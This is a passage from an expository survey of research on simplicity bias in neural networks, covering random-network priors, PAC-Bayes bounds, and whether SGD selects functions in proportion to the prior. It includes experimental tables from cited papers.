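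Adding layers strengthens the bias towards low entropy. Mingard and colleagues proved that in infinitely wide ReLU networks without constant terms, each additional layer lowers the average entropy or leaves it unchanged, for any set of inputs. With constant terms, the same holds if their variance is large enough; otherwise, it holds only after sufficiently many layers. In very deep networks, the probabilities of the functions "always 0" and "always 1" each approach 1/2. This prior is about as biased towards simplicity as possible, but it leaves almost no probability for the non-constant functions that a network would usefully learn.

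Changing how the inputs are encoded can remove the bias. If "off" is −1 instead of 0, a threshold unit without a constant term gives opposite inputs opposite outputs, so it outputs 1 for exactly half of all inputs, and every function it computes has maximum entropy. Mingard and colleagues describe this as the only exception they found. Adding layers or a constant term restores the bias.

### How many inputs must change to change the label?

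A function can also be simple in the sense that similar inputs get the same output. De Palma, Kiani and Lloyd (2018), in *Random deep neural networks are biased towards simple functions*, proved that random ReLU networks tend to have this property when the number of inputs n is large. They measure how many input bits one must flip to reach an input with the other label:

- For the nearest such input, the average distance is at least √(n / (2π ln n)).
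- If one flips bits in random order, the average number of flips before the label changes grows in proportion to n.

For a function chosen evenly from all possibilities, the corresponding averages are one flip and two flips, however large n is.

The proof treats the network as infinitely wide. Its outputs for any set of inputs then follow a joint Gaussian distribution, which makes the network a Gaussian process. Each output is a real number, and its sign is the label. Flipping one input bit shifts that number by at most about 2/√n of its typical size. The shifts from randomly chosen flips partly cancel, so h flips shift the number by about 2√(h/n) of its typical size, which is enough to change the sign once h reaches about n/4. Choosing the most damaging bit each time takes far fewer flips, so the nearest input with the other label is much closer.

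Simulations of networks with two hidden layers matched the first formula to within 1.5% and gave about n/3 for random flips. But the theorem concerns large n, and the simulations matched it only when n was about 100 or more. At n = 7 the formula gives a distance of 0.76, which is uninformative because the distance is always at least 1. Even at n = 100, an exhaustive search found that 38% of inputs were a single flip away from the other label. At n = 784, the number of pixels in a standard image of a handwritten digit, the formula gives 4.33. De Palma and colleagues trained networks to tell odd digits from even ones and found that the distance from random bit strings was still close to this value, while the distance from actual digits was much larger.

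The theorem supports a bias towards simplicity, but it is not a version of the coding theorem. Parity has a very short program, but flipping any one bit changes its output, and the result implies that its probability shrinks exponentially with n. De Palma and colleagues also say that all functions with this kind of robustness have low Kolmogorov complexity, which is true only relative to the maximum of about 2^n bits. For example, a majority vote over 100 bits could use a coin flip to set the output for each input with exactly 50 ones, which make up 8% of all inputs. The average input would be about four flips from the other label, roughly twice the distance that the theorem guarantees. But the function would have no short program, because describing the coin flips takes about 10^29 bits, roughly a twelfth of the length of its full table.

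### Transformers and recurrent networks

In *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions*, Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues (2022) extended the sampling to two architectures that process sequences, transformers and LSTMs. Transformers underlie most large language models. LSTMs are older recurrent networks, which process a sequence one symbol at a time and carry a memory forward. They measured each function's sensitivity, the chance that flipping one random bit of a random input changes the output. Sensitivity is 0 for a constant function, 1/n for copying one of n input bits, about 1/2 for a random function and 1 for parity.

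Each configuration had between 75 and 1,000 random networks, mostly with 20-bit inputs. With weights drawn uniformly between −10 and 10, much larger than a network would normally start with, most transformers had very low sensitivity. LSTMs were more sensitive, though still less so than random functions. The gap between the architectures was much smaller with the initial weights that practitioners normally use. Both then had low sensitivity, and transformers were somewhat lower.

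Depth also had a different effect than in the ReLU networks above. With uniformly drawn weights, extra layers made highly sensitive functions more likely in both transformers and LSTMs, although 12-layer transformers still tended to be less sensitive than one-layer LSTMs. Widening transformers made them less sensitive, but widening LSTMs had no comparable effect. Bhattamishra and colleagues tentatively suggest that random transformers are so insensitive because their attention weights, which control how much each position draws on the others, end up concentrated on a few positions, and that such transformers can compute only functions of low average sensitivity.

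A function that a short program can compute may be much more common in one architecture than in another, as parity again shows. If all 2^32 functions of five bits were equally likely, parity would have a probability of about 1 in 4.3 billion. Out of ten million small random LSTMs, about 1 in 30,000 computed it, which is roughly 140,000 times that probability. None of ten million random transformers did. Their true probability of computing parity could still be up to about 3 in ten million, so the experiment does not show that transformers compute parity less often than they would if all functions were equally likely. It does show that LSTMs compute it at least a hundred times as often as transformers do.

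*Trapped by simplicity* (2026) argues that transformers' preference for low-sensitivity functions makes them fundamentally less able to learn some Boolean functions from noisy inputs.

### Networks too large to count

In larger networks, the same function practically never comes up twice, so researchers have to calculate probabilities instead of counting. Valle Pérez and colleagues did this for a convolutional network, a type that applies the same small filters across an image. They took 1,000 images from CIFAR10, a collection of small photographs, drew random parameters for a four-layer network 250 times, and recorded which of two labels it gave each image. To calculate the probability of each labelling, they used the Gaussian process that the network approaches as it becomes infinitely wide. In that process, the outputs y for the 1,000 images have a probability density proportional to exp(−½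 yᵀK⁻¹y). The entries of the matrix K depend on the architecture and measure how strongly the outputs for each pair of images are correlated. The probability of a labelling is the chance that all 1,000 outputs have the signs that match its labels. This chance has no simple formula, so they approximated it.

Their measure of complexity was the critical sample ratio, the fraction of images that have a differently labelled input within a small fixed distance. It correlated closely with the calculated probability, with more probable labellings having lower ratios. This suggests that simplicity bias is not limited to networks with seven inputs. However, like De Palma's theorem, the ratio concerns robustness to small changes rather than description length. Each probability also covers all the functions that agree on these 1,000 images, even if they differ greatly on other inputs.

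The probabilities themselves are uncertain too. For ten images of handwritten digits, where counting is still possible, the frequencies from a finite network agreed very well with those from the Gaussian process. For 1,000 images there was no such check, but two approximations gave log-probabilities that differed by less than about 10%. A 10% error in the logarithm could still put a probability off by about 30 orders of magnitude, since each labelling would have a probability of about 10^(-301) if all were equally likely. The ordering of the labellings may well be right even if the absolute probabilities are far off.

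Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, studied Pythia 31M, a small language model with about 31 million parameters. They estimated how far the parameters can move from their trained values in various directions before the model's predictions change noticeably. From this they calculated that the chance of a random draw of the parameters landing within that region is about 1 in 10^360,000,000.

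A probability that small corresponds to about 1.2 billion bits, or 39 bits per parameter. This cannot be a tight estimate of the model's complexity, because storing the parameters at the usual 32 bits each takes only about 1 billion bits. The figure is too high partly because it covers only the region around one setting of the parameters, while other settings may behave in the same way. The method also tends to underestimate the size of that region, usually by millions of orders of magnitude without a correction that favours the flatter directions. Comparisons between networks may be more informative than the absolute number. Scherlis and Belrose found that networks that had overfitted their training data occupied smaller regions than networks that generalised well, as one would expect if simpler functions take up more of parameter space.

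Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, estimated what share of a network's possible weight settings reaches different levels of accuracy on training and test images, without starting from a trained network. Their networks had about 76,000 to 152,000 weights, each either +1 or −1. Their method takes a random walk through the possible settings and keeps adjusting it until it spends about equal time at every level of accuracy within a chosen range, so it can estimate the share of extremely rare settings. Because they sorted settings by accuracy and not by complexity, their measurements can show whether settings that generalise well take up most of the available space, but not whether the functions those settings compute are compressible.

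## Does changing the strength of the bias change how well networks generalise?

Random networks tend to compute simple functions, and trained networks tend to generalise, but the first fact need not explain the second. Nearly all the networks that researchers had sampled were strongly biased towards simple functions. Without weakly biased networks for comparison, researchers could not rule out that some other property caused the good performance. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) describe this as the weakness of the earlier work, including some of their own, in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, the published version of their 2023 preprint. They looked for a way to weaken the bias without changing the network's size, the data or the training method.

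### A dial for the bias

Each hidden unit applies a fixed function, called the activation, to the weighted sum of its inputs. Most of the earlier experiments used ReLUs, but Mingard and colleagues switched to tanh, an S-shaped curve that levels off at −1 and +1. When the weights are small, the sums stay near zero, where the curve is almost straight, so the network responds smoothly to its inputs. Large weights push most sums onto the flat ends, and the unit behaves almost like a switch that a small change in the input can flip. In a deep network, units that flip in one layer make others flip in the next.

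The typical size of the initial weights, σw, therefore controls the strength of the bias. At low σw the network is in the ordered regime, where differences between inputs shrink from layer to layer, and at high σw it is in the chaotic regime, where small differences grow. With infinite width and depth, an ordered network gives every input the same output, so its function is constant. Mingard and colleagues show that when width, depth and σw all go to infinity, the outputs for different inputs become independent. Each label is then equally likely to be 0 or 1, so all 2^128 Boolean functions on seven-bit inputs are equally likely.

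Scaling the weights doesn't change the strength of the bias in ReLU networks. Without constant terms, multiplying all the weights by 10 scales up the output but doesn't change its sign, which determines the label.

The main experiment used networks with seven on/off inputs and ten hidden layers of 40 tanh units. These networks can compute every function of those inputs. Mingard and colleagues drew the weights 10^8 times for each of several values of σw between 1 and 8. At σw = 1, the prior was very close to that of a ReLU network and followed Zipf's law. As σw rose, the preference for simple functions weakened.

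They then trained networks on target functions of varying LZ complexity. In each of 1,000 runs per target, they trained a network on a random half of the 128 inputs until it labelled all 64 correctly, then counted its mistakes on the other 64. On simple targets, networks with σw = 8 made significantly more mistakes than those with σw = 1. The gap narrowed as the targets became more complex, and on very complex targets both did badly. An unbiased learner, which picked at random among all functions that fit the training data, could only guess the unseen labels. At σw = 1 the function found most often was usually simpler than the target, whereas at σw = 8 the networks typically found functions more complex than the target. At other values of σw and other depths, too, networks generalised worse the further they were into the chaotic regime.

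Both networks have the same number of parameters and can compute the same functions, so capacity cannot explain the difference.

But the targets make the result look somewhat cleaner than it is. Simple targets were made by putting a chosen number of 1s in random positions, so the simplest had very few 1s or very few 0s. A network can do well on such a target by always giving the majority label. The bias towards low entropy could therefore explain part of the curve. Smaller tests with balanced targets suggest that this bias doesn't explain the whole curve. With five inputs and 16 training examples, the σw = 1 network could learn to copy the second-to-last input, a function that outputs 1 exactly half the time.

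The networks generalised worse on two other balanced targets, although both are simple to describe. One outputs 1 when the last two inputs are equal. It has low LZ complexity, but it never came up in 10^8 random draws at σw = 1, and the trained networks did not generalise well on it. The other was parity, on which they did worse than chance. So a short description is not enough for good generalisation, which seems to depend on how probable the network makes the function. With seven inputs and 100 of the 128 labels for training, however, the networks generalised well on both.

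### A learner with a complexity limit

A classical way to reduce overfitting is to forbid complex hypotheses. Mingard and colleagues imitated this by discarding every trained network whose function exceeded an LZ complexity limit, K_M. They did the same for the unbiased learner. With 100 of the 128 labels known, only 2^28 (about 268 million) functions fit the training data, so they could check all of them.

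When the limit was below the target's complexity, the learners typically could not fit the training data. Error was lowest when the limit equalled the target's complexity. Above that point, the unbiased learner's error rose roughly linearly with the limit, because each extra bit of complexity roughly doubled the number of functions allowed. The error of the σw = 1 network hardly changed, because it almost never learned the complex functions the higher limit allowed. The chaotic network could do as badly as the unbiased learner.

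In the plotted example, all the solutions that the σw = 1 network found in 10,000 samples had an LZ complexity of about 70 or less, while all those that the σw = 8 network found had a complexity of about 70 or more.

### Why a slightly weaker bias fails

A prior that falls as 2^(-K) cancels the growth in the number of functions, which is roughly 2^K at complexity K. If the prior falls as 2^(-aK) instead, the total probability at each K is proportional to

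2^K × 2^(-aK) = 2^((1-a)K).

For any a below 1, this total grows exponentially with K. The table shows this for an idealised case in which K runs from 1 to 128.

| a | How much more probable the simplest function is than the most complex | Share of draws with K of 64 or less | Median K of a draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 × 10^38 times | 1 in 2 | 64 |
| 0.9 | 3 × 10^34 times | 1 in 85 | 118 |
| 0.8 | 4 × 10^30 times | 1 in 7,100 | 123 |
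| 2/3 | 3 × 10^25 times | 1 in 2.6 million | 125 |
| 0 | equally probable | 1 in 2 × 10^19 | 127 |

Reducing the strength of the bias from 1 to 0.9 leaves the simplest function more than 10^34 times as probable as the most complex one, but the simpler half of the complexity range loses nearly all its probability.

The chaotic network is an example of this. Mingard and colleagues estimate that at σw = 8, the simplest functions are still about 10^25 times as probable as the average function. Each therefore has a probability of about 10^25 × 2^(-128), or 3 × 10^(-14). Fewer than 2^31 functions, about two billion, can have a K of 30 or less. Even if all of them were as probable as the simplest, together they would account for only about one draw in 16,000.

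A biased coin gives a feel for how little 10^25 means here. Suppose one fills in the 128 outputs by flipping a coin that gives 0 with probability 0.784. "Always 0" is then the most probable function, at 0.784^128, which is 10^25 times the average. But a typical draw has about 28 ones scattered at random and takes about 96 bits to describe. If the target really is "always 0", this coin still gets 22% of the unseen outputs wrong, however many training examples it has matched. (The network is not a coin, since its outputs are correlated, but the arithmetic of the factor is the same.)

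The factor of 10^25 is an extrapolation. No function came up twice in 10^8 draws at σw = 8, so the paper has no direct measurement of any function's probability. Instead, it extends the trend in P(K), the total probability of all functions with complexity K, down to the simplest functions and divides by an estimate of the number of functions at each level. The paper calls this approximation crude. Results from networks with five inputs, where only 4.3 billion functions are possible, give it some support. In those networks, the simplest functions did turn up at σw = 8, and P(K) grew exponentially with K.

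At σw = 1, P(K) was nearly flat, as the counting argument predicts for a = 1. According to the 2025 abstract, the bias "exactly counteracts" the growth in the number of functions. The plot can't establish exact cancellation, because its horizontal axis shows LZ complexity rather than program length.

One can also state the condition without a measure of complexity. If functions are ranked from most to least probable and the simpler ones come first, a function of complexity K has rank about 2^K. A probability of 2^(-aK) is then about rank^(-a), and a = 1 is Zipf's law. Mingard (2025), in *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks*, reports a proof that a prior of this form is necessary for efficient learning. A prior that falls more slowly with rank leaves an error that does not go away, and one that falls faster underfits many targets.

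### Predicting what training will find

If the prior drives the result, it should be possible to predict the trained networks from it. Bayes' rule gives the probability of a function f after seeing a training set S:

P(f|S) = P(S|f) P(f) / P(S).

Training stops only when the network fits every training label, so the likelihood P(S|f) is 1 if f fits them all and 0 otherwise. Its average over training sets of m examples is roughly (1 − ε(f))^m, where ε(f) is the fraction of all inputs that f gets wrong. A function that is wrong on 10% of inputs fits all of 64 independently drawn examples about one time in 850.

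The authors could not add this up over 2^128 functions, so they grouped functions by complexity and used

P(K|S) ∝ P(K) × ⟨(1 − ε)^m⟩,

where the brackets stand for an average over the five most accurate functions they could find at complexity K. The second factor depends on the target but not on the network. It peaks near the target's complexity, and the peak gets sharper as m grows. The first factor depends on the network but not on the target.

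The prediction captured the main trends in the complexities of the functions that 1,000 trained networks had learned, for several targets and training set sizes, at both σw = 1 and σw = 8. Using the single best function or the best 50 instead of the best five made little difference. This is a better test than the error curves, because the prediction uses no information about SGD and could easily have been wrong.

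The test is also coarse, because the prediction covers only how complex the learned functions are, and two learners could choose quite different functions of the same complexity. The step from all functions at a given complexity to the best five also has no derivation. Mingard and colleagues say it is justified only after the fact, by its success.

### The probability of fitting the data by chance

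The term P(S) in Bayes' rule is the total prior probability of all functions that fit the training labels. In other words, it is the chance that a network with random parameters would fit the training set without any training. A PAC-Bayes bound turns this number into a limit on the error. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", the name of a framework for guarantees of this kind.)

The simplest such bound takes only a few lines. A function that gets a fraction ε of inputs wrong fits m independent examples with probability (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(-mε). Allow each function f a probability of δP(f) of fitting the data by luck. These allowances add up to δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, every function that fits the training data satisfies

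ε(f) ≤ [ln(1/P(f)) + ln(1/δ)] / m.

The version that Mingard and colleagues use covers a learner that chooses among the fitting functions in proportion to their prior probabilities. Its average error satisfies

ε ≤ 1 − exp(−[ln(1/P(S)) + ln(2m/δ)] / (m − 1)).

With m = 64 and δ = 0.01, a uniform prior gives P(S) = 2^(-64) and an error bound of 57%, which is no better than guessing. The bound falls to 36% if random networks fit the labels once in 10^8 draws, and to 23% if they fit them once in a thousand. With so few examples, it cannot go below 14%, even for P(S) = 1. The bounds are loose, but they show how a prior can limit the error of a network that can compute every function.

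The formula contains no term for simplicity, so a prior that put most of its weight on a few very complex functions would get an equally good bound whenever one of them fitted the data. A bias towards simplicity therefore helps only if the target is simple too. A constraint can also rule out most functions without leaving mostly simple ones. For example, knowing that a Boolean function of seven inputs outputs 1 for exactly 32 input combinations cuts the number of candidates by a factor of more than 10^8, but most of the remaining functions are still complex.

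No learner beats guessing on average over all targets, so if a bias towards simple functions helps a network beat chance on simple targets, the network must do slightly worse than chance on others. There are far more complex targets than simple ones, so the shortfall on each complex target can be tiny, but for parity with five inputs it was large enough to see.

### Handwritten digits and photographs

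Mingard and colleagues repeated the experiment on two image collections, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10. They trained tanh networks with up to ten hidden layers of 200 units until the networks labelled every training image correctly, using 1,000 training images for MNIST and 5,000 for CIFAR-10. In both cases, error on new images increased with σw and with depth.

For MNIST they also measured the prior by sampling 20,000 random networks, with the critical sample ratio as the measure of complexity. Raising σw from 1 to 2 in a ten-layer network made complex labellings much more probable. When they made the target more complex by replacing a quarter or half of the training labels with random ones, the more strongly biased network's advantage shrank, as it had with the seven-input functions.

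The image results test the theory less closely, because the networks are too large for the likelihood to be calculated. The paper argues from the similarity of the patterns that the same principles apply. It limits its claim to why large networks generalise at all, and treats the question of which of two working networks generalises better as separate. It says that much of the recent progress of models such as GPT-4 probably comes from biases other than simplicity.

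In all these experiments, σw changes both the prior and where training starts. A chaotic network usually begins with a complex function, and in the tests with five inputs, training from there did not reach the simple functions in 10,000 samples. These experiments alone therefore don't show whether networks learn simple functions because those functions take up more of parameter space or because training begins close to them. The result is still more than a correlation, because changing the random initialisation changed how well the same architecture generalised, mostly in the direction the prior predicted.

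### The bias depends on the design

Before this work, Yang and Salman (2019), in *A Fine-Grained Spectral Perspective on Neural Networks*, had objected to the claim that neural networks are biased towards simple functions. They sampled 10,000 functions of seven on/off inputs for each of many combinations of activation, weight variance and variance of the constant terms. In a separate analysis of infinitely wide networks, they also varied the depth. They concluded that the bias depends crucially on the activation, the variances and the depth. ReLU networks had the bias. But in one setting, the network was equally likely to compute any odd function, meaning any function whose output flips when all its inputs flip.

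A fully connected network in the infinite-width limit can give equal probability to all 2^64 odd functions of seven inputs, including both "copy the first input" and parity. Yang and Salman prove that a weak form of simplicity bias, stated in terms of a function's frequency components, holds for all such networks. A network can therefore satisfy the weak form while having almost no preference among functions.

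Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Redshift*, examined more components. They evaluated random networks with two continuous inputs on a grid and treated the outputs as a greyscale image. They measured the image's complexity by how much of it consists of rapid oscillations (its Fourier frequencies), by the order of the polynomials needed to describe it, and by LZ compression. The three measures agreed closely.

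| Component | Effect on the complexity of random networks |
|---|---|
| ReLU activation | low complexity at every depth and weight size |
| GELU, Swish and SELU (smoother relatives of ReLU) | low, rising slightly with depth or weight size |
| tanh, Gaussian and sine activations | rises steeply with depth and weight size |
| Layer normalisation (rescaling each layer's sums to a standard mean and spread) | removes the effect of weight size |
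| Residual connections (adding a layer's input to its output) | very low for every activation, at any depth |
| Gating (multiplying units' outputs together) | higher, even with ReLUs |
| Number of units per layer | none |

The effect of depth therefore depends on the network. Going from two to eight layers favoured simpler functions in the seven-input ReLU networks that Valle Pérez and colleagues sampled, whereas adding tanh layers with large weights favours more complex ones. Some of these tests used larger weights than practitioners normally use at the start of training, but Teney and colleagues point out that the large internal signals in trained networks would have the same effect.

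They also built a network with no bias towards any frequency. It has a single layer of sine units, one for each frequency, and the random weights set only how strongly each unit contributes. The functions it computes with random weights look like white noise. Gradient descent can train it like any other network, but they found it practically useless because it has no bias towards any level of complexity.

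Transformers use layer normalisation and residual connections, which favour simplicity, but their attention layers multiply internal signals together, which weakens that bias. Teney and colleagues found that transformers with random weights produce sequences of low complexity, and that changes to the architecture can raise or lower that complexity. Mingard found that weight decay, a common method that keeps shrinking the weights during training, also strengthens the preference for simple functions in a simplified network with discrete weights, and significantly improves its generalisation.

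So not all neural networks share the strong simplicity bias of standard ones, and researchers may have arrived at it by selection. Teney and colleagues note that the field converged on today's architectures after trying and dropping many others, which is left out of explanations that credit every nonlinear network with good generalisation. ReLUs, residual connections and normalisation became popular mainly because they made deep networks easier to train, but Teney and colleagues suggest that the bias towards simplicity also contributed to their success.

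### Tasks where the bias hurts

If the bias helps only when the target is simple, a standard network should be a poor choice for some targets. Teney and colleagues give modular arithmetic as one example, where the answer is the remainder after a division. As the input increases, the remainder rises in steps of one and drops back to zero at regular intervals. This makes a sawtooth with many rapid changes, which ReLU networks are biased against. They report that networks with a bias towards higher complexity can generalise better on tasks of this kind. They also found a strong correlation between the complexity of an architecture's random functions and the complexity of what it learns. Matching the target's complexity is not enough, however, because two architectures with the same complexity score can still be biased towards visibly different patterns.

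A bias towards simplicity can also make a network generalise badly when the training data contain a shortcut, a superficial feature that happens to predict the label. If most photographs of cows show grass, detecting grass may be simpler than detecting cows and work almost as well in training. *Neural Redshift* reports that adjusting the bias can make a network less likely to rely on a shortcut.

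*A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* goes further and recommends distrusting simple solutions to hard problems. Computer vision took evolution millions of years and has occupied engineers for decades, so a trivial solution that seems to work is probably a shortcut. The paper proposes using a small, limited network to detect shortcuts. If even that network can solve the task, the dataset may contain one. Held-out examples from the same source often won't reveal the problem, because the shortcut works on them too. Mingard and colleagues tested networks on this kind of held-out example, so the lower error they found at σw = 1 does not show that a strongly biased network would learn the intended rule rather than a shortcut.

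## Does training select functions in proportion to this prior?

The size of the initial weights sets both the prior and the point where training starts, so varying it cannot show which of the two matters. A more direct test compares trained networks with random networks that fit the same data. If each function appears equally often in both groups, training selects functions in proportion to the prior among those that fit the data, and random networks that fit the data are a good guide to trained ones.

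Let P_B(f|S) be the Bayesian posterior, which is the prior restricted to functions that fit the training set S and renormalised. Let P_SGD(f|S) be the probability that training from random initial weights ends at f. The hypothesis is that P_SGD(f|S) ≈ P_B(f|S). SGD would then reach each function with about the same probability as drawing random parameters until a network makes no training errors, but far faster.

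SGD is not guaranteed by definition to select functions in proportion to this prior, as the two-input threshold unit shows. Suppose the only training example is the input 10 with output 1. The second input is 0, so gradient descent changes only w1. Half of the random starts already have a positive w1, and training leaves them unchanged. In the other half, w1 rises in small steps until it is just above zero, and training stops. If w2 is negative, it is then almost certainly larger in size than w1, so the unit computes "x1 and not x2". With a loss that keeps decreasing as the output grows, further training would raise w1 until it exceeded w2 in size, and the unit would compute "copy x1".

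| Function | Renormalised prior | Training stops at the first fit | Training continues indefinitely |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 or x2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| copy x1 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/2 |
| x1 and not x2 | 1/4 | 3/8 | 0 |

For the input 11, the output is 1 with probability 3/4 under the renormalised prior, 5/8 if training stops early, and 1 if training continues. So training does not always select functions exactly in proportion to the prior, and the useful question is how large the differences are in real networks.

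### A million training runs

In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020), Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues estimated both probabilities. In their main experiment, a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units learned to tell odd from even digits using 10,000 MNIST images. They counted two functions as the same if both gave the same labels to 100 test images, which leaves 2^100, or about 10^30, possible functions. They trained the network a million times from fresh random weights, stopped each run after the first pass through the data that left no training errors, and counted how often each labelling of the test images came up.

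Sampling random networks until one fit 10,000 labels would have taken too long, so they estimated P_B using the Gaussian process that describes an infinitely wide network. They used a formula to condition this process on the training data, then drew a million samples. The formula treats the labels as target values of −1 and +1 and favours outputs close to those targets. This is stricter than requiring the right sign, so the samples only approximate the renormalised prior.

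The SGD and Gaussian process samples agreed closely. The same few tens of functions made up 90% of the probability in both sets, and each function's two probabilities typically differed by less than a factor of ten. For comparison, the average function has a probability of about 10^(-30). The 913 functions that appeared in both sets accounted for 97.7% of the training runs and 99.96% of the Gaussian process samples. Average test error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the Gaussian process.

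This agreement provides fewer independent pieces of evidence than there are functions. Mingard and colleagues also found that errors on different test images are roughly independent, so one can predict a function's probability by multiplying the error rates of the individual images. Most images are easy for both methods, so much of the agreement comes from both having trouble with the same few images.

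Still, two accurate learners do not always agree this well. The paper also sampled functions from the neural tangent kernel, which describes gradient descent in an infinitely wide network with infinitely small steps. These functions had a similar error, 1.69%, but covered only 65.8% of the SGD runs. In this test, random sampling predicted the results of real training better than an idealised version of training did.

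The correlation also held for convolutional networks on Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), an LSTM that learned to classify film reviews from 45,000 examples, and a small network trained on 301 radar measurements of the ionosphere. Some of these tests used cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification. The match was looser in those tests, possibly because Mingard and colleagues could only approximate the Gaussian process probabilities for that loss.

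### Optimisers, batch sizes and wrong labels

P_B does not depend on the training method, so any effect of the method is a bias that training adds. Mingard and colleagues tried four common variants of SGD, and the results of all four correlated well with P_B. Adam and Adagrad gave nearly the same distribution, but RMSprop and Adadelta gave a noticeably different one.

Batch size, the number of examples used for each update, had a clearer effect. With Adam and cross-entropy, average error rose from 1.13% at a batch size of 32 to 2.20% at 128 and 2.67% at 512. Quadrupling the learning rate at 512 lowered the error to 2.14% and gave the leading functions nearly the same probabilities as at 128. With squared error, larger batches improved generalisation. Mingard and colleagues call these effects second order, which is fair compared with a prior that varies over hundreds of orders of magnitude,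 but an error rate that more than doubles is a large effect for someone choosing between two systems.

The agreement mostly broke down when 20% of the training labels were replaced with random ones. The functions that both methods found still covered 99.3% of the Gaussian process's probability but only 24.3% of the optimiser's. Average error was 5.8% for the Gaussian process and 13.4% for the trained networks. So training found nearly all the functions that the prior favours, but about three quarters of the time it ended at functions absent from the Gaussian process samples.

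This fits Mingard and colleagues' explanation for the agreement elsewhere. They compare the volume of parameter space that computes a function with the function's basin of attraction, the set of starting points from which training reaches it. If the volumes differ by many orders of magnitude, the basins probably differ in roughly the same way, even though many other things affect them. Wrong labels leave many functions with similar probabilities, so those other influences can determine which function training finds. The argument is heuristic. If it is correct, the hypothesis will hold only where the prior strongly favours a few of the functions that fit the data.

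### Guessing until a network fits

The volume hypothesis is the related claim that, among the parameter settings that fit the training data, those that generalise well take up most of the volume. It could be true even if SGD and random sampling found different functions, as long as both found ones that generalise well. Equal test accuracy therefore cannot prove that SGD samples functions in proportion to the prior, but a clear difference would show that it doesn't.

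Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, tested the volume hypothesis without a Gaussian process. Their "guess and check" method draws every parameter uniformly between −1 and 1 and repeats until a network labels all the training images correctly. They used a LeNet, a small convolutional network with over 10,000 parameters, and between 2 and 32 training images from two classes of MNIST or CIFAR-10. The training sets had to be tiny because the number of guesses needed grows exponentially with the number of images. If each guess had a 50% chance of labelling each image correctly, fitting 32 images would take about four billion guesses.

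Chiang and colleagues reported that randomly guessed networks reached test accuracy comparable to SGD's. But they compared networks with matched training loss, after rescaling the weights so that a network could not lower its loss just by making its outputs larger. In slides about the work, they say SGD would do much better without this matching, because most guessed networks have a higher loss. They also trained networks on larger datasets with search methods that use no gradients, such as changing one parameter at a time, and generalisation was again similar. They note that this does not directly support the volume hypothesis, since such a search does not sample at random either.

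Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, repeated the comparison and found a problem with the starting weights. Weights between −1 and 1 are unusually large for such a network. Once it classifies the training images correctly, its large outputs make the loss very small, the gradients nearly vanish and SGD effectively stops. With 16 images of the digits 0 and 7, and 2,000 networks for each method, they found:

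| Method | Average test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Guess and check | 82.8% |
| SGD, starting weights between −1 and 1 | 83.6% |
| SGD, standard starting weights | 96.3% |

Rescaling the weights does not help guess and check, because it does not change the labels these ReLU networks predict. The random networks therefore made more than four times as many errors as properly trained ones, which means SGD was not sampling functions in proportion to the prior here.

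Peleg and Hein tested whether SGD did better only because it started somewhere favourable. They started SGD from networks that guess and check had already found, all of which fitted the training images perfectly. In almost all cases, further training improved their test accuracy, and they ended up no different from ordinarily trained networks. The networks that generalise well therefore take up only a small part of the volume that fits 16 images, and SGD reliably moves into that part.

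Making the networks wider improved SGD but not guess and check, and did not change the chance that a random network fits the data. Peleg and Hein conclude that the benefit of width comes from training. Making the networks deeper worsened guess and check and usually made SGD worse or no better, so Peleg and Hein attribute the effect of depth to the architecture. Both findings come from two-class problems with very little data, and Peleg and Hein do not claim that depth hurts in general.

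### Why a random network can generalise at all

Guess and check did worse than SGD, but its 82.8% accuracy is far above chance, even though the method uses only the training labels. Buzaglo and colleagues (2024) proved that networks drawn at random from those that fit the data generalise if a much narrower "teacher" network could have produced the labels. *Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, 2026) explains and extends this result.

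The proof counts copies of the teacher inside the larger network. Suppose each weight takes one of Q values, including zero, and the large network has D layers of W units. To embed a teacher with w units per layer, choose w units in each layer of the large network. Give the connections among them the teacher's weights, and set the connections into them from all other units to zero. (If the teacher has fewer layers, the spare layers just pass its signals on.) This fixes about w × W weights per layer. The remaining weights can take any values, because nothing they compute reaches the output. A random draw therefore computes the teacher's function with probability of at least about

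Q^(-wWD).

The teacher fits all the labels, so P(S), the chance that a random network fits them, is at least this large. Putting this lower bound into the PAC-Bayes bound from the previous section limits the average error on m examples to roughly wWD ln(Q) / m, ignoring smaller terms. Pakman and colleagues explain the same idea in terms of guessing. If a fit takes about 1/P(S) guesses, the method has in effect chosen from only that many hypotheses, however many functions the network could compute.

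For example, a network with five layers of 1,000 units and weights of −1, 0 or 1 can copy a teacher with 10 units per layer by fixing about 50,000 of its five million weights. The bound guarantees an error below 10% with about half a million examples, compared with about 50 million if every weight had to be fixed. Random networks often do much better than the bound in practice, but the calculation shows how unused parameters can make simple functions common.

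With continuous weights, the exact copies have probability zero, so Madhow and Wang count networks whose weights are close to those of a copy. This works only if small weight changes do not change the teacher's output too much. Their general bound is multiplied by the teacher's depth. They also allow some wrong training labels, but if a fixed fraction ε of labels is wrong, the limit on the error grows as W × ε, up to further factors, where W is the number of units per layer. With 1,000 units per layer and 1% wrong labels, W × ε is 10, which is above the maximum possible error rate of 1.

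In these theorems, a function is simple if a small network can compute it, which is not the same as having a short program. The theorems are about random sampling, so they would hold even if SGD behaved quite differently from it.

### Does the gap close with more data?

Mingard and colleagues found close agreement with 10,000 training images, and Peleg and Hein found a large gap with 16. Pakman and colleagues suspected that training-set size explains the difference, and used their random-walk method to study training sets of 30, 300 and 600 images. The table shows results for their basic network, whose weights are all +1 or −1. "Random" is the most common test accuracy among all weight settings that fit the training images.

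| Training images | MNIST, random | MNIST, gradient descent | Fashion-MNIST, random | Fashion-MNIST, gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 31.7% | 58.8% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 62.1% | 76.5% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 67.3% | 76.4% |

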